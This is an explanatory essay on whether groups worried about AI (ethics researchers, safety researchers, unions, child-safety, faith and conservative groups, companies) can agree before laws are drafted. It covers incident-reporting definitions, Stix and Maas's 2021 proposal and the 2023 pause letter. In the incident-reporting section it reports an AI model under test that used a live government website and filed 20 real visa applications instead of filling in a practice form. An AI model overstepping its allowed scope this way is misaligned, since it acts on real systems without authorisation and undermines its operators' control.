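# Seeking common ground on AI before writing laws

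## What agreeing before drafting means, and who would have to agree

Legislators began to take up artificial intelligence seriously in the early 2020s, and people pressed them for laws for very different reasons. Some worried about software that rejects job applicants because of their race, and others feared future systems that nobody could switch off. By late 2026 the European Union had its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois had laws on the most capable AI models. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

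Agreeing before drafting is one strategy for getting from that disagreement to a law. Before anyone writes a bill, the groups that worry about AI settle what their words mean, work out which worries they share, and then take a joint demand to legislators. Arnold and Toner (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University, made the political argument for this in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*. They wrote that researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about catastrophe were attacking each other, which helped lobbyists who opposed rules of either kind. They named policies that both camps could back, including more technical expertise in government, outside audits and a public system for tracking AI incidents. Agreeing on terms early also matters for drafting, because the wording of a statute determines who must obey it, and changing it later takes another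 vote.

The opposite view is that the law should come first and agreement can follow. One reason is urgency. Labour groups including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told House Democrats that workers "cannot afford to wait", HR Dive reported. Another is that people who would never meet will still comment on the same published draft. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, tried this in June 2026, releasing a draft of nearly 270 pages for comment before introducing a bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A modest law may also produce the facts that the groups lack. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later rules.

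Talking first should help if the groups disagree because they misunderstand one another, but if they want different things, it may only postpone a vote that some of them have to lose. That delay would hurt the companies least.

### The groups

AI ethics researchers study the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor conditions for the workers who label its training data. Civil rights groups worry about much the same harms. Both want binding rules in place of company pledges, and both tend to oppose preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Bolden reported in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that after the November 2026 elections, more than 50 civil rights, consumer and technology watchdog groups urged Democratic leaders to keep anyone who would accept preemption from chairing key committees.

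AI safety researchers fear accidents, misuse and above all loss of control over systems more capable than their makers. They want the government to set mandatory standards and independent experts to test the models. Both demands appear in a September 2026 letter to the Senate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations. Pause campaigners go further. Morgan (2026) reported that the protest group Stop AI seeks a permanent international ban on developing AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) describes a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

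Unions fear that employers will use AI to cut jobs and monitor the workers who remain. They want Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal law, and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labour, wants states to stay free to regulate. Writers and performers worry that systems trained on their own work will replace them. The Writers Guild of America East joined the AI Now Institute, an AI ethics research body, in backing a "People's Action Plan" against the Trump administration's AI programme. But some building trades unions have teamed up with businesses to push their own rules for data centres, and Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reports that this is a source of tension within the labour movement.

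Child safety and family groups fear chatbots that push children towards suicide and tools that turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative cited both dangers when her group joined a lawsuit to halt AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. These groups want safety rules for the products children use. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies also signed the September letter to the Senate, but its signatories left chatbot rules for children out of their minimum demands and mentioned them only as another issue that deserved attention.

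Faith groups fear that machines will take over judgements and relationships that belong to people, and they have joined calls for laws to keep humans in charge. Some also try to influence AI companies directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups at a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, and that campaigners for regulation were sceptical of it.

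Conservative populists such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, distrust the power a few technology firms hold over everyone else. Bannon has joined unions and faith groups in calling Silicon Valley's deployment of AI reckless, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They want the law to prevent concentrated power and hold companies accountable.

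Some AI company staff fear what their employers are building. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues when he resigned that the world was "in peril", according to Morgan. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, has warned of risks much larger than a nuclear power plant meltdown, Common Dreams reported. At a minimum, staff who speak out want legal protection from retaliation.

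AI companies fear conflicting state laws and say they also fear losing ground to China. They want a single federal standard, and many have preferred voluntary commitments to binding ones. In September 2026, according to CBS News, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia joined a non-binding White House accord on internal monitoring and outside audits.

### Five depths of agreement

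"They agree" can mean at least five things:

1. Shared words: people mean the same thing by the same term.
2. Shared concerns: they fear the same outcomes.
3. Shared principles: they hold the same view of what ought to happen, for example that companies should answer for the harm their systems do.
4. Shared policy: they back the same instrument, such as a licence, a ban or a duty to disclose.
5. Shared legal text: they accept the same sentences, in a form that a court could apply.

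A group can stop at any of these kinds of agreement. A lobbyist and a Stop AI protester can mean the same thing by "frontier model", the usual term for the most capable general models, while one sees an export industry and the other sees the end of humanity. Two parents' organisations can share a fear of chatbots but disagree about whether the state or the family should decide what a teenager uses. Shared principles also leave much open. Arnold and Toner found that both research camps broadly agreed that developers of unreasonably risky AI should be liable for damage, but that does not settle who may sue or what they must prove.

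People also don't have to go through these depths of agreement in order. Groups with quite different fears can settle on the same policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

### An illustration: a duty to report AI incidents

Suppose all these groups want a law that requires AI developers to tell the government when something goes wrong. This example uses real definitions and bills, but the negotiation is hypothetical, and some of the motives are inferred from what each group fears.

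Agreeing on broad wording looks easier than agreeing on a precise definition. Everyone would accept that an AI incident means "something went wrong", but Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, say that no consensus on a definition existed as of July 2025. Their working definition is an event that caused harm or could have. The name of the practice also varies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report, uses "adverse event reporting" and notes that people in transport and workplace safety say "incident reporting".

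Different groups want the duty for different reasons. AI ethics researchers and civil rights lawyers want a record of harm that people already suffer, so that a wrongly refused loan no longer looks like an isolated case. AI safety researchers want early warning. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI backed it as a way to catch risks before they grow (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). A union would want to hear when scheduling software injures its members, as it does with other workplace accidents.

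For child safety groups, an AI incident is a chatbot encouraging a suicide, and a faith group may have the same kind of conversation in mind. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, included both harm from AI companions and the use of AI to develop biological weapons in its list of reportable incidents. Conservatives who distrust both Silicon Valley and regulators can support a duty to report incidents because it does not tell firms what to build. Staff would gain an official channel for reporting problems. Companies would learn from their rivals' failures. Several, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) says it covers only national security and public safety.

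Disagreement begins at the level of principles, over what an incident report is for. Wei and Heim, who examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States, distinguish between learning and accountability. Few reporting systems achieve both, because a company that expects to be fined for what it reports has reason to keep quiet. Aviation leans towards learning. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international rules require aviation investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Engineers and companies would welcome that approach, but the parents of a dead teenager would have little reason to, since their lawyer needs a candid account of what failed and who knew. Hoefer (2026) also describes this tension in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Wei and Heim propose separate systems,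 for instance a voluntary one for learning and another that can lead to audits.

If the groups accept that and turn to the mandatory system, they are discussing policy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Three of these are easy to bargain over. Moran's bill gives developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, they have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Violations cost up to $1 million each, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Secrecy would be harder to negotiate. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts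 the reports from California's public records law and provides for an anonymised yearly summary. That suits companies but doesn't give the ethics researcher the public record she wants.

The trigger is where legal text divides the groups, because it decides whose harm counts. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions and find the deepest difference between those that require actual harm and those that include near misses. Three events show what hangs on it. One is real: in 2026 an Anthropic model under test, told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, found the live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, Hoefer reports. The department processed none of them. The other two are a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and hiring software that rejects applicants by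 race. A plain reading of five wordings, which is not a legal ruling, gives this:

| Wording | Visa forms filed during a test | Chatbot and suicide | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (volunteer-run): alleged harm or near harm | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, an intergovernmental body: harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or communities | No | Yes | Yes |
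| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | No | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | No | No, unless it counts as loss of control | No |
| US federal guidance of October 2026: "control incident" | Yes | No | No |

AI safety and child safety groups could campaign together for "incident reporting" and find out only when they saw the draft text that it covered just the incidents that one side cared about. The voluntary federal guidance concerns AI agents (systems that act on their own in software) exceeding their operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside gets hurt.

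The groups split over "harm" along similar lines. Most of SB 53's triggers require a death, an injury or a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. Those numbers give companies a clear threshold. The European wording includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which civil rights groups would ask for, but DLA Piper (2025) reports broad complaints from industry that its terms are vague. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) say even that wording is too narrow because it leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards.

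People would also have to agree on who must report. SB 53 covers "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. An AI safety researcher may be satisfied with covering those few firms, since the danger she fears comes from them. But a company that sells hiring software is far below the threshold, as is an employer who uses it. The EU applies its reporting duties more widely, with separate ones for providers of "high-risk" systems and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, as Freshfields explains. A harm can therefore fit the definition of a serious incident without anyone being required to report it.

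People who would legislate first say the words can be corrected later. SB 53 provides for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list leaves out "critical safety incident", so the review can change who reports without anyone having to reconsider what counts as an incident.

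Real attempts at agreement seldom move through the five depths this neatly, so four questions help compare them. Who took part, and which groups stayed away or were not invited? How deep did the agreement go? What law followed, if any? What happened to that law, since a governor can veto it, a legislature can delay or rewrite it, and Congress can override it?

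## The 2021 proposal to agree on policies without agreeing on reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes a strategy based on Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Charlotte Stix was a doctoral researcher in Eindhoven who also coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wrote for scholars who all wanted AI policy but disagreed about which dangers to prioritize, and advised them to leave that disagreement unresolved for now and work together on the policies both sides wanted.

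### The two camps

People commonly divided these scholars into a "near-term" camp, which roughly matches AI ethics, and a "long-term" camp, which roughly matches AI safety.

Others had already tried to bring near-term and long-term AI researchers together. Seth Baum called in 2018 for "presentists" and "futurists" to reconcile, and in 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh proposed bridging what looked like two separate research communities. Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) describes the hostility behind these calls. Some near-term scholars dismissed long-term worries as a distraction from real problems, while some long-term scholars thought their problem was far more important than everyone else's.

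Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the labels themselves were part of the trouble, because they run together four separate choices:

- Capabilities: whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to look at immediate effects or at effects far in the future.
- Certainty: whether to stick to well-understood problems or take on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to care about harm at every scale or put very large harms first.

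Each of these is a spectrum, and a position on one doesn't determine a position on the others. For example, someone might study today's algorithms because the inequality they cause could last for generations, which makes the work near-term in one sense and long-term in another.

The labels also lead people to argue with positions nobody holds. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. They recommend that researchers spell out the beliefs behind their priorities.

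Stix and Maas agree that this would help, but their own plan doesn't depend on that conversation succeeding. They trace the division to three sources:

Scholars differ over how much uncertainty they will tolerate before calling for action, and over what counts as evidence. When a present-day model fails in an odd way, one researcher sees a small-scale preview of how an advanced AI might depart from its makers' intentions, while another sees only a bug in that model.

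Stix and Maas only touch on values. Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss them in more detail, explaining that some prioritize people alive today, while others focus on wherever the harm could be largest.

**What policy can achieve today.** Stix and Maas think this source of disagreement matters most. They argue that today's problems affect how vulnerable society will be to later dangers, so long-term scholars have reason to care about them, even if they might suppose these problems will have no lasting effects. Such scholars might also think nobody can usefully write rules now for systems that don't exist yet, but Stix and Maas say few people seem to hold this view deeply.

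That last reply is based on their impression of the field. They call their map of the disagreements an indicative sketch and suggest improving it with interviews or opinion surveys. Other researchers have since tried to measure the divide.

### Sunstein's judges and Rawls's citizens

Stix and Maas borrowed the idea from law. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes judges who hold incompatible views about justice but must decide many cases quickly and keep working together. He observes that they manage this by agreeing on who wins and on a narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper theory. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, explains that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they reach agreement by moving to something more particular.

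People can also support the same law for different reasons. One supporter of a law on endangered species may believe that people have duties to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and a third may hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Some people support legal protection for unions because unions are democratic, others because they keep the industrial peace or protect basic rights. These laws can work without their supporters agreeing on the reasons.

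But Sunstein also uses the term for cases where people accept a general principle and disagree about what it requires. For example, they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators have created large regulatory agencies this way, by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety" and letting people who were not party to the agreement work out what those words require. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that abstract agreements help people write a constitution and particular ones help them live under it. Stix and Maas want the particular kind, in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.

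The philosopher John Rawls proposed a related but more demanding idea, which he called an overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a free society can stay together when its citizens will never share one religion or moral philosophy. He answered that each group may find grounds within its own outlook for endorsing the same conception of political justice. In his example, one person supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, another because he follows Kant or Mill, and a third because the political values seem sufficient in themselves.

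Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that people keep only while it suits them. To tell the two apart, he imagines that one group becomes dominant and asks whether it would still support the arrangement. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test because both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so either would have dropped toleration once it had the power.

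Sunstein says he is mainly interested in people who disagree on general principles but can agree on individual cases, while Rawls is more interested in people who disagree on particulars but can agree on abstractions. Rawls also requires more commitment. His citizens must support the shared principles on moral grounds and keep supporting them when the balance of power shifts, while Sunstein's judges only have to agree on the case in front of them.

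Stix and Maas treat Rawls's overlapping consensus and Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement as broadly similar, and build on Sunstein's idea. This makes agreement easier to reach, but probably also easier to lose. If AI safety researchers came to dominate AI policy, for example, they might stop pressing for limits on workplace surveillance. Rawls would count an agreement as an overlapping consensus only if they would continue, but Sunstein's idea does not require this.

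Rawls adds that agreement on principles is worthless unless people also agree on how to assess the evidence that the principles are being met. The near-term and long-term camps disagree about evidence, so both could demand that models be "safe" and still disagree about whether a particular model is.

Stix and Maas also don't discuss how judges differ from campaigners. Judges have a strong reason to find common ground because a court has to decide the case, whereas campaigners can walk away and lobby on their own. Sunstein suggests that the virtues of these agreements may extend to democratic politics, but he doesn't work that out in detail, and he thinks politics has more room than courts do for arguing about high-level principles.

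### When to set theory aside, and for what

Stix and Maas set two conditions for bypassing a theoretical dispute. First, the dispute must look relatively intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because there is too little time to reason it through. Second, both sides must need to address an urgent practical problem.

Their paper gives mixed support for the first condition. They argue that people exaggerate the differences between the camps, but a good conversation might clear up exaggerated differences, and then there would be no need to bypass them. They allow for both possibilities by saying that even deep differences needn't prevent cooperation. It still matters whether the differences are deep or exaggerated, because that decides whether scholars should spend the next year talking through their reasons, as Prunkl and Whittlestone would like, or drafting proposals.

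They then name four policy areas where both camps could cooperate:

1. Norms for publishing and sharing AI research. Some scholars fear that criminals will exploit it or that language models will spread misinformation, and others fear the long-term result of developing advanced AI in the open. Both could ask researchers for more caution.
2. International regulation of military AI. Activists, lawyers and institutions from both sides had already worked on this together for years, among them the Future of Life Institute.
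3. Protecting public debate from AI-enabled disinformation. Both camps need a public that can still make informed decisions.
4. Protecting people from opaque systems that steer what they see and do. The near-term worry is manipulation and surveillance. The long-term worry is "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones.

The proposal also recommends joint research on what works, such as whether companies fix a biased product after someone publicly identifies it, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do.

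Most of this is still some way from a policy. Stix and Maas's example of a real agreement is a certification scheme with specified safety tests, and they propose nothing as specific for any of their four areas. They come closest in the fourth, where they mention restricting such tools and holding those behind them accountable. A union or a company could learn from the list which subjects the scholars want to discuss, but not what it would have to accept.

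### Three precedents

Stix and Maas cite three older disputes about new technology to show that cooperation is worthwhile. They present them as illustrations and hedge some of their claims. All three have problems as evidence.

In 2003 a chemistry magazine published an exchange between Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, about whether anyone could ever build machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas draw on research by Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, who found that media coverage turned an uncertain field into a set of irreconcilable positions. Stix and Maas conclude that a divided community missed a chance to promote responsible development, but nobody can know what a united field would have achieved. The quarrel also didn't keep nanotechnology off the political agenda, since President George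 W. Bush signed an act on nanotechnology research in the same month that the exchange appeared. The act mostly provided money and coordination for research, which may be the missed opportunity that Stix and Maas have in mind, but a united field might well have asked for the same.

In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on safety precautions for the experiments. Stix and Maas credit the openness of the scientists and lawyers there with stimulating public interest and informing policymakers.

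Most of those present were biologists. A few lawyers also attended, and journalists came to watch. Environmental groups, laboratory technicians and people living near the laboratories had no organised part in it. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, argued in an open letter that the biologists developing the technique couldn't be trusted to regulate it alone. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

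After Asilomar, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded, but private companies could choose whether to comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. Many biologists, by then less worried about the hazards, lobbied against them. Binding rules came from places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council passed an ordinance in 1977 after a panel of residents had studied the issue. Asilomar suggests that united experts have influence, but some of these experts later used theirs to prevent legislation, and people who were not at the meeting helped to produce one of the few binding laws.

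In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Stix and Maas credit an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose shared understanding policymakers come to rely on. Its members opposed missile defence, largely agreed on concrete goals, and built relationships with officials at home and scientists in the Soviet Union.

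This is the best of the three cases, since it ended in a binding agreement. But the network consisted of people who already opposed missile defence. The wider field was divided. Prominent scientists and strategists testified in favour of missile defence, and the Senate split almost evenly over an American system in 1969. Both governments also had their own reasons to want a limit, including the cost. Rawls uses a treaty between rival states as his standard example of a *modus vivendi*, because each side keeps it only as long as it sees an advantage. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002.

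A bigger difficulty is that the participants in both successes largely agreed on their reasons, so neither case shows that people can succeed without such agreement. The experts who opposed missile defence did so because they shared a theory of nuclear deterrence. The biologists at Asilomar were mostly worried about the same thing, dangerous organisms escaping from the laboratory.

Stix and Maas briefly mention a better example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Governments with very different philosophies accepted the same list of rights. But the Declaration states principles and was not itself a binding treaty, so it shows that people can agree in this way on general language, the outcome that worries Stix and Maas most.

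### The argument as premises

With the examples set aside, the argument looks like this:

| Premise | Support that Stix and Maas give |
|---|---|
| AI needs policy urgently. | Assumed. They say so openly and expect many scholars to agree. |
| Scholars divide into near-term and long-term camps, or believe that they do. | Partly shown. They cite others who describe the split and call it "fuzzy". |
| The camps won't settle their dispute in time. | Assumed, again openly. |
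| The dispute leaves room for joint work. | Argued for disagreements about what policy can achieve, and much less for disagreements about values. |
| Both camps want some of the same policies. | Made plausible in four areas, with existing cooperation in one, military AI. |
| A united community has more influence on policy than a divided one. | Assumed, with the three precedents as illustration. |
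| So the camps should cooperate on shared policies and set their reasons aside. | Conclusion. |

The argument depends mostly on the premise about influence. If that premise is false, the camps could still cooperate, but they would gain little from it. Stix and Maas state the premise as an assumption and give reasons to believe it. If scholars compete for policymakers' attention, each group may undermine the others' credibility. Policymakers who see experts quarrel in public may start to treat them as just another set of interest groups. Arnold and Toner reasoned much the same way three years later when they warned that infighting helps lobbyists.

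The premise is plausible, but it could fail. Separate groups may reach politicians who would never listen to a single coalition. A legislator may ignore even unanimous experts when companies or voters want something else. It may also be unclear whether unity leads to success, because experts unite more easily on issues where they face little opposition and might have won anyway.

The premise is also about scholars. Stix and Maas were trying to join two parts of one research community, whose members read each other's papers and broadly share the aim of responsible AI. Their plan did not include unions, churches or parents' groups. Extending the premise to these groups means assuming that they can set their reasons aside as easily as academics can, even though they answer to members and often have no tradition of working together.

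### Limits and objections

Stix and Maas admit three limits. Each is close to an objection that an opponent of the whole approach might raise.

An agreement on policies alone may be brittle, because people who skip the argument about reasons don't know where their agreement stops. They may find out only when a new development in AI puts them on opposite sides. An opponent would say the strategy hides a conflict without settling it. Stix and Maas accept much of this. They call such agreements a stopgap and say deeper debate is necessary over longer periods. But they don't explain how anyone would notice that an agreement was about to break, or who would have a reason to reopen the debate while the coalition was winning.

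The agreement may also be premature. If the two camps had kept talking, they might have found a policy both liked better. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others may dispute their views on how urgent AI policy is and how hopeless the underlying disagreement is. They offer no evidence for these views beyond their expectation that many colleagues share them.

Impatient critics object instead that building any coalition among scholars delays laws that people need now. Stix and Maas would probably answer that their method is quick because it skips the slowest step, agreeing on reasons. They also warn that ways of thinking about AI will harden, that public opinion may turn, and that others may organise faster, for instance around the idea of an AI arms race. In the meantime, they would use existing rules, which they call second-best tools but often better than waiting.

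Another risk is that the camps agree only on vague principles, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the groups stop debating their principles and get no policy in return. They had reason to worry in 2021, when organisations were issuing AI principles in large numbers. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), which carried a summary of their paper, opened with the institute's founder celebrating a growing convergence on universal principles. Stix and Maas note that critics of such principles see only an appearance of agreement that hides tensions. To guard against this, they would tie every agreement to concrete, actionable policies. But the more concrete a policy is, the more it exposes the disagreements that the method was supposed to avoid, as the example of incident reporting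 suggests.

Vague language can be useful, as Sunstein's example of regulatory agencies shows. The terms "feasible" and "a margin of safety" led to rules because legislators had also created an agency with the power to define them. A coalition of scholars that agrees on "responsible AI" has no such agency to define the term.

An agreement can also be precise but weak if it covers only what everyone wants and leaves out what matters most to one side. Stix and Maas reply that the camps needn't merge, and that each can keep pursuing the projects that interest only its own members. That is a fair answer for scholars, who can publish as many proposals as they like. It is less reassuring when a legislature passes one AI law and moves on, because the measures that only one camp wanted may not get another chance for years.

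## The 2023 pause letter and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

In 2021, Stix and Maas advised the AI ethics and AI safety camps to agree on policies without trying to agree on the reasons for them. In the 2023 pause letter, campaigners worried about advanced AI presented their policies together with their reasons. AI ethics researchers liked some of the policies but rejected the reasons. The dispute that followed is the best-known example of the division that any attempt to find agreement before writing laws has to deal with.

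### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI development continued. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. The letter said governments should impose it if the companies didn't arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

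Near the end, the letter said lawmakers should establish regulators dedicated to AI, a way to track the most capable systems and the largest pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, an auditing system, liability for harm that AI causes, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to handle economic and political upheaval. Most of the rest of the letter gave reasons. The institute described an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their creators couldn't understand or control, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization.

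More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of the smaller AI firms Stability AI and Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* added the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the author Yuval Noah Harari and some engineers at DeepMind.

Very few of the letter's signatories had any part in writing it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, other experts, and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, so the 30,000 signatures show support for a finished document. The institute said that not all signatories agreed with every part of it. The text also leaked early, and pranksters or opponents added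 false names to the list.

The central demand was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply above some threshold, but it didn't propose one.

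### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the institute cited a 2021 paper by Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", argued that language models string together likely words without understanding them, and that developers were ignoring the problems caused by making them ever larger, including bias and energy use.

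They didn't want to be cited for this purpose. Three days after the letter appeared, the four published a reply on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with the letter that it was time to act, that people need a way to recognise synthetic media, and that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make decisions about AI. They disagreed with it about three things.

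One disagreement was over which harms deserve attention. The four pointed to companies that exploit workers and take other people's data, to synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and to the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that the letter addressed none of these, which is an overstatement, because the institute had asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and had called for watermarks and liability. But its letter doesn't mention discrimination, or the people who label data and filter violent content for AI companies. A footnote in the letter also listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. The four objected that eugenics has done real harm since the nineteenth century and still does.

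In its FAQ, published the same day as the reply, the institute said that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, that it had supported the EU's AI Act, and that people could work on present and future dangers at once. An ethics researcher could fairly ask why none of that was in the letter.

They also disagreed about who is responsible. The institute described a race that was carrying everyone along. The four answered that the race was not inevitable, because companies chose to build these systems for profit. In their view, talk of "digital minds" misleads people into blaming the software instead of its makers. The institute had asked for liability too, but the disagreement led to different priorities. A pause on larger models would have left every existing product on the market, as the FAQ confirmed. The four wanted companies to disclose their training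 data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products put out. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants under automated surveillance, to have a say.

The third dispute was over which AI risks deserved attention. The four called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

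The two sides agreed on a fair amount of policy. Both wanted watermarking, some form of legal responsibility for developers, and regulation that the companies couldn't write for themselves. Stix and Maas would have seen a possible agreement there. Probably none followed because the letter required its signatories to endorse not only the policies but also an explanation that the ethics researchers thought was harmful. They also traced that explanation to "longtermism", roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people today, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology. It is hard to agree on a policy and set aside the reasons for it when one side sees the other's reasons as part of the problem.

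The letter's main demand was not met. The leading labs kept training larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk later founded his own AI company, xAI. The institute changed its approach somewhat. In October 2023, it and Encode Justice, a youth group, published a joint letter in which they asked for three specific US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

### The one-sentence statement on extinction

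On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the prevention of human extinction by AI "a global priority", like the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories of the statement on AI extinction included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award for their work on AI. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* also lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

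Altman, Hassabis and Amodei hadn't signed the March letter, which would have required them to stop work on their next models. The May statement named no measure, no deadline and nobody who had to act. The organisers deliberately kept it short. In their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement should "open up discussion".

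The statement was almost the reverse of what Stix and Maas had proposed, because its signatories agreed on a reason without agreeing on any policy. A researcher who wanted to ban advanced AI could sign, and so could a chief executive who believed his company should build it first because he would be more careful than his rivals. In terms of the five depths, the signatories shared a concern and one very general principle about priorities.

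To critics in AI ethics, the company signatures confirmed a suspicion that talk of extinction serves AI companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects ways it can do so. Such talk makes the companies' products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It can also persuade politicians that only the companies understand the danger, lead to rules that large firms can afford and small ones can't, and draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. Bristow and colleagues conclude that academics and campaigners may help the companies without meaning to.

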